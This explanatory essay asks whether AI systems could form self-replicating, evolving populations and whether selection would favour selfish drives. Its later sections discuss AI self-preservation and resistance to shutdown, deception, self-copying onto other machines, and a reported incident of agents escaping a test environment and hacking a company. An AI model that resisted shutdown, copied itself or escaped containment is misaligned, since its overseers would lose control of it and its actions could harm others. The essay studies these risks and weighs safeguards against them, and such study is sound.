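# Could AI systems become a self-reproducing species, and what would replication do to their goals?

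## Copying, reproduction and natural selection

A self-replicating AI system would be one that sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Biologists and computer scientists discuss such systems mostly as a possible danger. They compare them to bacteria and viruses, which copy themselves, pass their differences on to their copies, and become good at spreading over many generations. The earliest well-known statement of the worry is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler that The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in 1863. Butler predicted that machines would one day rule over people, but conceded that they still needed people to multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry gave the subject its current name in *Evolvable AI* (2026), which uses the term for AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Szathmáry's institute,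 the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says such systems "may soon" meet all the criteria, which implies that they do not yet.

This subject raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether AI systems could form populations that copy themselves, inherit differences and evolve. The second is what drives such copying would favour, and whether they would differ from the ones the makers intended. A drive here means a lasting tendency to bring about some kind of outcome, such as staying in operation, whether or not the system represents that outcome as a goal.

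Copying does not always lead to evolution. When a company sends the same update to a hundred million phones, nothing evolves, because the copies are identical and no later version descends from any one of them. Evolution can also occur without any tendency to seek copying. Most bananas in shops come from plants that have no viable seeds. Growers multiply them by replanting offshoots, and generations of growers have picked the variants they liked, so the plant has spread across the tropics while losing the ability to reproduce by seed.

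In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for Quillette, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the effect of selection on AI systems depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Müller and colleagues call human-directed selection, in which people decide which systems to keep and copy, the "breeder" scenario. Their "ecosystem" scenario is undirected selection, in which nobody chooses and the systems that remain are those that persist and spread.

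### The three conditions

The population geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection needs; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited one. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
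2. Differences in fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. An individual's fitness is the expected number of successors it leaves in a given environment.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

The population changes as long as these conditions hold. They do not require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as chromosomal inheritance. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one of them divides faster. So neither the absence of DNA in programs nor the presence of spare computing power rules out evolution in software.

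A test-tube experiment that Lewontin describes shows most clearly how little the conditions for natural selection demand. Sol Spiegelman's group put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made more RNA, with occasional mistakes, and some of the mistaken versions copied faster and took over. One variant resisted a substance that slows RNA synthesis. With that substance present, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant one every 2.0 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. Over 41 minutes with the substance present, the ordinary molecule would double ten times and the resistant one about twenty, so from equal starting numbers the resistant one would end up more than a thousand times as common. Its fitness advantage therefore depended on its surroundings. The RNA was able to evolve even though it contributed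 only its sequence and the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it.

### A five per cent advantage

Selection can be slow to show and then quick to finish. The rule for a population without mutation appears in Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, as part of a review of the biological theory:

new share = old share × fitness of the type ÷ mean fitness of the population

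Suppose 1 copy in 1,000 is a variant that leaves 5% more successors than ordinary copies do. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies starts at 1 to 999 and grows by 5% each generation. Since 1.05 to the hundredth power is about 131.5, the ratio is about 131.5 to 999 after 100 generations and about 17,293 to 999 after 200.

| Generation | Variant's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.1% |
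| 100 | 11.6% |
| 150 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 94.5% |

An observer would have trouble noticing any change during the first fifty generations. How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. 200 generations take less than seven months if each copy makes its successors within a day, but two centuries if a generation is a yearly product release.

The calculation leaves out chance. A variant that exists as a single copy, with 1.05 successors on average, will usually disappear early by chance. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the line dies out about nine times in ten. The calculation also assumes that every copy inherits the whole advantage. The Price equation, which is more general, adds a term for changes that occur during copying.

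The rule has another limit that matters a good deal for AI. It describes only a variant's share of the population, which can rise even as the population dies out. Suppose R is the mean number of successors each copy leaves. If ordinary copies have an R of 0.9 and the variant has an R of 0.945, the variant leaves 5% more successors and still takes over, but both are heading for extinction. A lineage, a chain of copies linked by descent, can grow only if its R is above 1.

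### Replicating, reproducing, evolving

Copying, reproduction and natural selection are easy to confuse. The biologist Richard Dawkins broadly defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes a sheet of paper on a photocopier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, revised 2022) uses the photocopier to show that readers of copies care about the text and ignore the machine, even though the machine does all the copying. For questions about evolution, it is more useful to define a replicator as something whose structure is copied and also affects how often it is copied, which is close to what Dawkins called an active replicator. A chain letter that promises good luck to whoever forwards it fits this narrower definition, but a tax form hardly does, since the tax office prints as many as it needs whatever the wording.

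An entity reproduces when it gives rise to a new individual of the same kind that can do the same. The useful distinction here is whether it does so with its own machinery or depends on something else's. In Godfrey-Smith's classification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a bacterial cell is a "simple" reproducer because it takes in energy and raw materials but uses its own equipment. Viruses and chromosomes are "scaffolded" reproducers, because another entity, or a larger unit they belong to, reproduces them. "Collective" reproducers, the third class, have parts that can reproduce largely by themselves. Scaffolded reproducers can still spread widely, as influenza does every winter.

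Evolution happens to populations over generations, not to individuals, and it does not require exact copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a parent of size 0.75 has three offspring and a parent of size 1 has four. The offspring resemble their parents only faintly, with the smaller parent's averaging 0.85 and the larger parent's 0.9. The mean size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879, because the larger parent left more offspring. Some philosophers hold that differences in persistence can be enough, even without offspring, though such a population shrinks towards zero because it cannot replace its losses. High-fidelity copying is better thought of as what lets selection build something complex over many generations than as a requirement for evolution.

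### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine could reproduce with its own equipment, as a bacterium does. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, but there seem to be two obstacles to a machine doing the same. First, a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product as well as the equipment to carry out that description, so the product should always be simpler than the builder. Second, if a machine carries a description of itself, a complete description would have to include that description, and a description of that, without end.

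Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which elementary parts float in large numbers; he thought about a dozen kinds would suffice. The machine in the reservoir has these components:

- A, a constructor. Given a description of any machine, it builds that machine from the floating parts.
- B, a copier. Given any description, it makes an identical second one, without acting on what is in it.
- C, a controller, which sets A and B to work in the right order.
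- I, a description of A, B and C together.

The controller first has A read the description and build a new set of A, B and C. It then has B copy the description and puts the copy in the new set. Finally, it detaches the new machine. The offspring is complete, including the description, so it can reproduce too. The description covers only A, B and C. It does not have to describe itself, which would cause an infinite regress, because B copies it. The design therefore uses one description twice, as instructions to build from and as data to copy without interpreting. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, calls this double use the fundamental aspect of the design. Cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it to pass on. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene five years before Watson and Crick published the double helix.

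Von Neumann's design also allows heritable variation, which may be the more important part for evolution. The description can include an extra device F, which the machine builds alongside its offspring. A random change in the part that covers A, B or C will usually end the line, but a change in the part that covers F leaves reproduction intact, and every descendant from then on builds the altered F. If F affects how many offspring the machine leaves, all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a threshold of complication can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce or build something more complicated.

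### What a copy of an AI system consists of

A current AI system has several parts. Its core is the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model behaves. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte. Running the model requires another program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic that turns input into output. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act as well as answer. It also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools and passes it instructions. The agent has a prompt containing its standing instructions, and often notes it has kept from earlier work. All of this needs hardware, which for the largest models means a set of specialised processors with enough memory to hold the weights.

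A model's weights resemble the description in von Neumann's design. A file transfer copies them byte for byte without interpreting them, and software later uses the same bytes to run the model. But the weights describe much less than von Neumann's description did. They contain no blueprint for the processors or for the program that loads them, and the constructor and the copier are both outside the model, in operating systems, networks and data centres. A model may have learned enough about software to rebuild some of that machinery, but that skill has to be tested. Without it, an AI system is a scaffolded reproducer, like a virus. The hardware corresponds to von Neumann's reservoir, since a file transfer can't create it and it must already exist wherever a copy is to run.

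A copy of an AI agent inherits only the parts that are copied. If a developer starts a new instance from the same weights and prompt, it doesn't receive the notes the previous instance wrote. Someone can copy the notes too, even to an agent that runs on a different model. Digital copying is close to perfect, so random errors like those that produced variants of Spiegelman's RNA contribute almost no variation. Variation has to come from other changes, such as when people retrain a model or rewrite its prompt, or when an agent edits its own notes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want assessors to examine the whole agentic system around a model. That seems right, since the prompts and notes in a population of agents could keep changing even if the underlying model's weights were frozen.

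Today people make nearly all of these copies, or write the rules that software follows to make them. Companies start and stop instances in data centres, mostly through scheduling programs that add more when demand rises. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Harris includes this human control in his theory by defining an AI program's fitness as the computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants.

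In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, the geneticist Walter Bodmer (2022) recalls a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He argues that they cannot unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. This is plausible as a condition for displacing people, but evolution does not require it. By Bodmer's own premise, natural selection acts on any replicating system in which heritable variants with different replicative potential can arise, and this includes systems that people copy. AI models differ from one another, developers build on some and retire others, and new versions often start from the weights of old ones. On Lewontin's undemanding terms, this is probably already evolution, like that of bananas, which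 people also propagate.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but worry that it allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. That transition would require the copies to keep making copies, with inherited differences that affect how many each one makes.

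## Whether AI systems fit the definition of a species

Biologists have never settled on one definition of a species. The one most people learn at school, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr made standard in the 1940s, groups organisms that can interbreed and have fertile offspring. Others group organisms by shared descent or by the role they play in their environment. AI models meet each definition only in part. Bacteria also meet each one only in part, but they evolve, so a poor fit is weak evidence that AI systems cannot evolve.

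### Interbreeding, descent and ecological role

Bacteria fail the interbreeding test because they reproduce by dividing in two, without a mate. A virus relies on its host cell to copy it. Yet both evolve quickly, as antibiotic resistance and new influenza strains show. Microbiologists mostly sort bacteria by their DNA rather than by interbreeding. One common convention puts two bacteria in the same group if a particular gene matches at 97% or more of its positions.

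People can merge two AI models by averaging their weights, which is closer to mating than anything bacteria do. The merged model often keeps some of the abilities of both. This usually works only if both models descend from the same base model. The units inside a neural network have no fixed order, so units in the same position in two unrelated models may have different functions, and averaging their weights jumbles those functions. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, usually changes the weights only a little and keeps the units aligned. By the interbreeding test, a base model and its fine-tuned versions would therefore form one species. But the gene exchange that holds an animal species together happens without outside help, while models merge only when someone merges them, and most are never merged.

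Definitions based on descent treat a species as a branch of the family tree. Families of open-weight models fit this fairly well, because people fine-tune a published base model and others then fine-tune the results. Merged models fit less well, because each has two or more parents. Developers also train small models on the answers of larger ones, which passes on abilities but not weights. A company may train its next model from random starting weights and sell it under the old name, so the product line continues even though the line of descent has ended. An agent's weights, prompt and notes can also come from different sources, so that each has its own family tree.

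The ecological definition, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1976, treats a species as a lineage with its own niche. AI models fit this definition worst. Unrelated models write code for the same customers, and a programmer can often replace one with another by changing a line of configuration. The same weights can also be used to write code in one session and teach French in the next.

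The descendants of one open-weight base model are probably the closest thing AI has to a species, though they fit the definition rather loosely. Müller and colleagues' warning about evolvable AI does not depend on whether AI systems count as a species.

### More or less Darwinian

How well a population of AI systems could evolve matters more than what its members are called. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a way to judge this in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and each member a Darwinian individual. Lewontin's conditions only sort populations into those that can evolve and those that cannot, while Godfrey-Smith places them on several scales at once. According to a review of the book (2015), paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures, while marginal cases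 barely qualify as Darwinian populations.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich apply these scales to AI. Their examples of marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but never clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which reproduce but do not mutate. They expect AI development to fall well short of the paradigm, mainly because engineers direct so much of it. That seems right for AI development as a whole, but the parts of an AI system score differently on the scales.

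A fitness landscape is smooth when a small inherited change makes only a small difference to success. Deleting one character from a program often stops it from running, but a slight change to a model's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly, which is why gradual training works. Rewording a prompt rarely breaks an agent, since language models handle paraphrase well. A population of agents that rewrite their prompts should therefore improve by small steps more easily than a population of randomly mutating programs.

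Evolution also works better when success depends on an individual's own characteristics. A model may run on a hundred million phones because the manufacturer made it the default, or be copied less because its licence forbids commercial use. If copying depends on distribution deals, some models can have far more copies than others while selection has little effect on how the models behave.

Reproductive specialisation is another of the scales. In most animals, only the germ line (eggs, sperm and the cells that make them) passes anything on, and the rest of the body dies. A hosted chatbot is similar, in that its stored weights act as the germ line and each session ends without altering them. An agent that keeps notes and hands them to its successors has no such division, so it is closer to slime moulds, which Boudry and Friederich count as marginal. However, plants also lack a strict division,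 and this has not stopped them from evolving.

Viruses are scaffolded reproducers too, so being scaffolded does not make AI systems marginal. Griesemer's stricter account of reproduction, which he describes in *Scaffolded Development* (2013), would exclude AI systems. It requires material overlap, meaning that the parent passes some of its matter to the offspring, as a dividing cell does, and a file transfer passes on no matter. Godfrey-Smith objects to this account by citing prions, transposons and retroviruses. A retrovirus copies its RNA into DNA inside the host cell, and the cell then makes new RNA from that DNA, so the offspring may contain no atoms from the parent. HIV is a retrovirus and evolves fast enough to defeat drugs, so material overlap can't be necessary for evolution.

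An AI system's dependence on outside machinery also matters because a data centre's owners can decide what runs there, whereas a cell's ribosomes will translate almost any suitable RNA that reaches them.

### What counts as one individual

Godfrey-Smith points out that we must know whether one organism is the parent of another before we can talk about heritability or fitness. This is harder to establish for AI than for cats, because the individual could be the weight file, the running session, or the agent together with its memory.

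Botanists have a similar problem counting individuals. Strawberries send out runners that root and become new plants, which can live on alone if the runner breaks (Godfrey-Smith 2018, *Philosophy of Biology*). This could be described as one individual growing or as a parent reproducing. The botanist John Harper's terms allow both counts. Each separate plant is a ramet, and all the ramets with a common genetic origin make up one genet. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the answer may depend on the context, since identical twins deserve two votes in an election but perhaps form a single unit in some other sense.

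By Harper's count, a chatbot with 50,000 open sessions is one genet (genetic individual) with 50,000 ramets (copies). If each session is an individual, the population rises and falls daily with customer use, but it doesn't evolve, because sessions start out identical and pass nothing on. If the weight file is the individual, its successors are the files people derive from it, and a generation may last months. If the individual is an agent with its memory, its successors are the agents that receive its notes, and a generation may last an hour.

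In evolution, an individual is anything that varies and passes on its differences, and one AI deployment can contain more than one kind of individual. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on the same weights, and each agent keeps its own notes. Every night, a program deletes the notes of the 500 agents that finished the fewest tasks and copies each remaining set to two agents. The notes would evolve under a rule that people wrote, while the weights stayed the same.

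### A virus, a bacterium, a worm and an agent

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. It is a useful fourth case to compare with the two microbes and the language-model agent.

| | Virus | Bacterium | Computer worm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied material | RNA or DNA | DNA, with the rest of the cell | Program code | Weights, harness, prompt and notes, or only some of these |
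| Copying machinery | Mostly the host cell's | Its own | The infected computer's | Operating systems, networks and data centres |
| Source of energy | The host cell's metabolism | Food or light, through its own metabolism | Electricity that the computer's owner pays for | Electricity and processor time that somebody pays for |
| Main source of variation | Copying errors and recombination | Copying errors and genes from other bacteria | Edits by programmers | Retraining, merging, and edits to prompts and notes |
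| Size | About 7.5 kilobytes for 30,000 bases | About 1.2 megabytes for 4.6 million bases | From under a kilobyte to several megabytes | About 54 gigabytes for 27 billion weights, plus a little text and code |

Each base in a genome counts as two bits, because there are four possible bases. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 bases, which is 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases, which is 9.2 million bits, or about 1.2 megabytes. A model with 27 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, about 47,000 times as much as the bacterium's genome and 7.2 million times as much as the virus's.

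A model's size makes it harder to run than to move. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer a 54-gigabyte model in a little over seven minutes. But the receiving machine needs enough fast memory to hold the weights, and most computers lack it. Storing each weight in half a byte cuts the file to 13.5 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can handle, but it somewhat reduces the model's quality.

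This changes if the weights do not have to be copied. Many agents send their requests to a model that runs elsewhere, so copying one requires only the harness, the prompt and perhaps some notes. A 1,200-word prompt takes up about 7 kilobytes, almost exactly as much as the virus. Such an agent resembles a virus much more closely than the full model does, because it is a short set of instructions for large machinery that is already in place.

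### Where the comparison with microbes breaks down

AI systems differ from organisms most obviously in how accurately they are copied. Boudry and Friederich cite an estimate that eukaryotic cells, such as those of plants and animals, make at most one mutation per ten billion base pairs when they copy their DNA. A 54-gigabyte model holds as much information as 216 billion base pairs, so at that rate it would pick up to 22 errors per copy. But software compares a short numerical fingerprint of the file before and after a transfer and sends the file again if the two differ, so the copy normally has no errors. This keeps a lineage of models from decaying, but it also removes copying errors as a source of variation.

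AI systems can also inherit acquired traits. An agent's successors can inherit everything it wrote down, while a blacksmith's children do not inherit his muscles. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this, along with improvement by design, among the ways evolvable AI would differ from organisms. The computer scientist Luc Steels, a co-author of the paper on evolvable AI, calls the potential speed "deeply alarming". The speed could indeed be great, because a useful or mistaken note can reach every agent in the next generation if they all read the same file, whereas an animal's mutation spreads only through its descendants.

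Boudry and Friederich put most weight on deliberate redesign. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, and they can replace a whole architecture at once, whereas organisms evolve mostly by small steps. People choose both which variants to try and which to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the second choice matters more. They add that AI systems that redesigned themselves would also choose with foresight, so even then selection need not be blind.

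This is a good argument against expecting AI to evolve just as animals did, but selection can still operate when designers have foresight. If several AI systems design their own successors, the designs that leave more successors will become more common, whether or not any system planned it. Foresight affects how good each design is, but no single system controls the competition among them.

In borrowing whole components, AI systems resemble microbes more than animals. Bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria (horizontal gene transfer), and antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. Müller and colleagues see a parallel in AI. According to the technology site Stuff, they argue that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and incorporate code that provides them. Bacteria can't search for the genes they need. They take up whatever genes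 happen to arrive, and selection determines which ones persist.

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages share innovations so freely that the family tree becomes a tangle. This seems to go too far, because bacteria trade genes widely and are still among the best examples of evolution in action. Sharing does change what researchers need to track. Biologists studying antibiotic resistance often follow the resistance gene through many species of bacteria, and researchers studying AI agents might have to follow a tool or a passage of a prompt through many models. Weights are harder to trade in pieces, for the same reason that unrelated models do not merge well, so most borrowing probably happens in the code and text around the model.

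### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that AI devices do not evolve by natural selection on their own, but that a person and an AI device together could. Evolution has joined separate individuals before. The complex cell arose when two microbes merged, and the descendants of one of them are the mitochondria that now supply the cell with energy. Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole.

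The surroundings of the new whole can impose a means of reproduction before it has one of its own. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment in which researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which together look yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and used samples from each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community shown after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, the mixture lasted. The communities could not reproduce by themselves, but the regular transfers gave them a way to reproduce, and selection among communities then overrode selection among cells.

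The human equivalent of the transfer schedule would be a rule that copies the contents of parents' AI devices onto their children's devices. Rainey thinks this already happens to some extent when parents hand down phones with their apps and data. He considers the objection that the same would be true of hammers, which people also make, improve and pass on. He answers that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI learns from a person and prompts immediate action, so people and AI could quickly come to depend on each other.

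In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg extend the idea to an AI system that spreads through society without replicating. It would persist, learn from people and probably modify its own code in response to feedback. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. In it, Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". Rainey sounds more wary in the later *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), warning that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in charge, and that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

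The 2026 article also separates three routes more carefully. In the first, AI systems shape human evolution but do not reproduce. Rainey puts current language models here and describes their condition as "persistence without descent", because companies retrain and update them much as a person keeps learning. He accepts that this route alone creates no new individual, but the other two would. In the second, replicating AI lineages could become tied to people, and in the third, children could inherit AI systems from their parents.

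"Persistence without descent" fits a single hosted service that its owner keeps updating, but it fits open-weight models poorly, because many fine-tuned versions can branch from one base model and have descendants of their own. Selection through inheritance from parent to child would be too slow. A rare variant with a 5% advantage needs 200 generations to take over, which is 5,000 years at 25 years a generation, and few programs last even ten years. A supplier's routine update could also overwrite whatever the parents' device had learned, and if most families use the same few models, there will be little variation to select from.

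Rainey's example of businesses is more plausible. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually have offspring. If a portable AI system held a company's routines, training procedures and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy it to start a similar company. Competition might then favour the combinations of business and AI that founded the most successors, and people might keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines. Generations could last years or months. A business and its AI would not have to think as one to evolve together. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats what further organisation would make an evolutionary individual a cognitive one as a separate question.

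### How to tell whether a deployed population is evolving

Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to recognise when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- autonomous replication, or the creation of new instances
- prompts, memories, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), tools, code or policies that persist and pass to successors
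- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or making new tools
- selection pressures, which may come from benchmarks, user engagement, market performance or the evasion of controls
- access to the outside world through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or the workflows of institutions

To show why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The agent shows variation and persistence, but its self-revision is closer to learning than to evolution because it has no competing successors.

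Rana and Singh would also tie the release of a system to explicit thresholds. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke, and the system would have to pass shutdown tests that the developer had specified beforehand. These controls are sensible, but most are rules that a system either keeps or breaks, and Rana and Singh give no figures for how much replication or heritable variation is too much. A deployment could also have all five properties without evolving, for instance if every variant left the same number of successors.

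The most useful part of the proposal is probably the demand for lineage records, which would show which prompts, memory states, adapters and merged models came from which. These records could help separate the effects of selection from those of a developer's changes. In an invented example, half of a population of agents ask for extra computing time on 10% of their tasks and the other half on 30%, so the average is 20%. Each agent in the first group leaves two successors, and each in the second leaves three. If the successors behave exactly like their parents, the average rises to 22%. Suppose the developer also sends out an update that makes every successor ask 5 percentage points more often. The average then reaches 27%, with 2 points of the increase coming from selection and 5 from the update.

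Averages alone would not be enough to tell these causes apart. With lineage records, an investigator could check whether successors resemble their parents more than other agents, and whether agents with the trait leave more successors over several generations. Holding the weights fixed would rule out retraining as the cause, and comparing agents with the same price and default settings would rule out some commercial causes. Even a positive result could reflect human choices, as it does for bananas. The evidence for undirected selection would be stronger if the trait kept spreading while operators tried to remove it, and if each copy left more than one successor on average without anyone starting those successors.

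## The argument that selection would produce self-serving drives

Evolution alone would not make AI systems dangerous, just as it did not make bananas dangerous. The claim that evolving AI would be dangerous also needs an argument about which traits selection favours. In the best-known version of that argument, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary forces could make the most influential future AI agents selfish, even if many of their developers want the opposite.

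### Competition and selfishness

The argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people take to keep AI systems safe.
2. Natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour. It produces altruism only in limited circumstances, and those do not hold in AI development.

Hendrycks interprets Lewontin's conditions broadly. He replaces heredity with "retention", which requires only that later systems resemble earlier ones, so imitation counts as well as copying. On this view, even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because engineers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. Nearly all AI development therefore counts as evolution, so meeting the conditions does not by itself show which traits will spread.

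To explain why competition would weaken safety, he imagines companies that give their agents different rules. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better and help its owner gain on more scrupulous rivals. He also expects the systems with the fewest constraints to improve fastest and drift furthest from what their programmers intended. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this competition.

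His historical evidence starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers could inspect its rules. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was stronger and more versatile but much harder to understand. Large language models then turned out to have abilities their developers had not anticipated. This history shows people giving up transparency, which helps with safety, to get better performance, but it does not show selection for a drive, because a system can be opaque without any tendency to keep itself running.

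Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends anything. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mothers then mate again sooner. A gene for sparing all cubs would not last long, because males that carried it would father fewer cubs.

Hendrycks expects several traits to help AI systems spread. Systems can win users by being useful or by only appearing useful. People reward a model for answers they believe are true, so when they are mistaken, they reward it for agreeing with them. Systems that gain influence and resources can do more for their owners, who then have more reason to keep them. He also lists deception, gathering strategic information, and a system's ability to copy itself onto other computers.

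His example of self-preservation compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one so integrated into daily operations that removing it would cause trouble. Suppose companies remove half of the easy ones each year but only a tenth of the entrenched ones. After five years, 3% of the easy ones and 59% of the entrenched ones remain. Most later versions will then build on the entrenched ones, even if neither kind of system wants anything.

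"Selfish" has a broad meaning in this argument. Hendrycks says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly, even without any intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI system that helps people build systems that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to interpret. By these definitions, a spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work was also selfish, even though it would not resist deletion. The claim that influential AI systems will be selfish could therefore come true because they displace people, even if they have no drives of their own.

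### Why selection would not favour altruism towards people

Animals help each other, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not evolve to help people. In Boudry and Friederich's summary of his answer, altruism can evolve when it benefits genetic relatives, or when the helper gets something back, either from the individual it helped or from others. Hendrycks thinks neither condition is likely to hold for AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking.

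Biologists usually state the condition for helping relatives as Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours an act of help when

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two as a result. Two agents that run on the same weights and prompt are close to identical, which puts r near 1, so selection of this kind would favour agents that help each other. A person and an AI agent share no inheritance in the relevant sense, so r is near 0 and no benefit to the person is large enough to satisfy the rule.

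Strangers can benefit from returning each other's favours. Suppose an agent gives up c to help another, gets back a favour worth b, and has a chance w of dealing with the other again. Steady cooperation is better for the agent than cheating once when w is greater than c ÷ b. For example, if helping a person takes 1 unit of computing time and the person's help is worth 4, cooperation is better when the chance of meeting again is above 25%. If the person's help is worth only 0.8, the chance would have to exceed 125%, so cooperation is never better. Hendrycks's worry fits this case, since AI systems gain less from people as they become able to do more for themselves.

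AI systems now gain almost everything from people, who pay for the electricity, own the hardware and decide which systems to copy, so the condition for returning favours is easily met. Help that depends on that condition could stop once AI systems no longer needed people, so this part of the argument depends on who will control the means of copying.

### Reasons to stay in operation and drives to stay in operation

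An older argument for expecting AI systems to protect themselves does not involve evolution. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable planner a reason to stay in operation. For example, a chess-playing robot that plans well enough can work out that it will win no more games once someone unplugs it. It then has a reason to resist being unplugged, and even to copy itself to other machines. Boudry and Friederich quote his prediction that AI systems will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers build them otherwise. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because systems with different goals converge on the same means.

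Omohundro's argument requires a system with a goal, the ability to plan, and some understanding of what being switched off would mean. It could apply to the first such system. Selection requires none of these abilities, but it does need a population with inherited differences and enough generations for those differences to add up.

The two arguments also predict different behaviour. Suppose someone tells an agent to free as much memory as possible on a server where the agent is the largest program running. A planner whose only goal is the task would shut itself down. A system descended from thousands of generations of copies that stayed running might not, because its tendency to stay running never depended on the task. Evolved drives can persist even when they no longer help the creature that has them. Hendrycks mentions the human appetite for sugar and fat, which makes people prone to obesity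 where food is plentiful.

The remedies would also differ. Developers could try to meet Omohundro's argument by giving a system goals that include accepting shutdown, but that would do little against selection if variants without such goals kept spreading. The two processes could reinforce each other. If some agents avoid shutdown because doing so helps with their tasks, and they leave more successors as a result, selection could preserve the habit after it stops being useful for those tasks.

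In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative" but takes Darwinian selection more seriously because it is proven to produce selfish creatures. In his essay for Quillette, he objects that instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context and do nothing unless someone asks them something.

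This describes a chatbot better than an agent, which can keep working for hours after a single instruction. A reader replying to Boudry cited an incident from July 2026, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had a task at the time, so the incident fits Omohundro's account better than an account of inherited drives. It also shows that an agent given a narrow target can still act well outside it.

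### Evolvable AI and imperfect control

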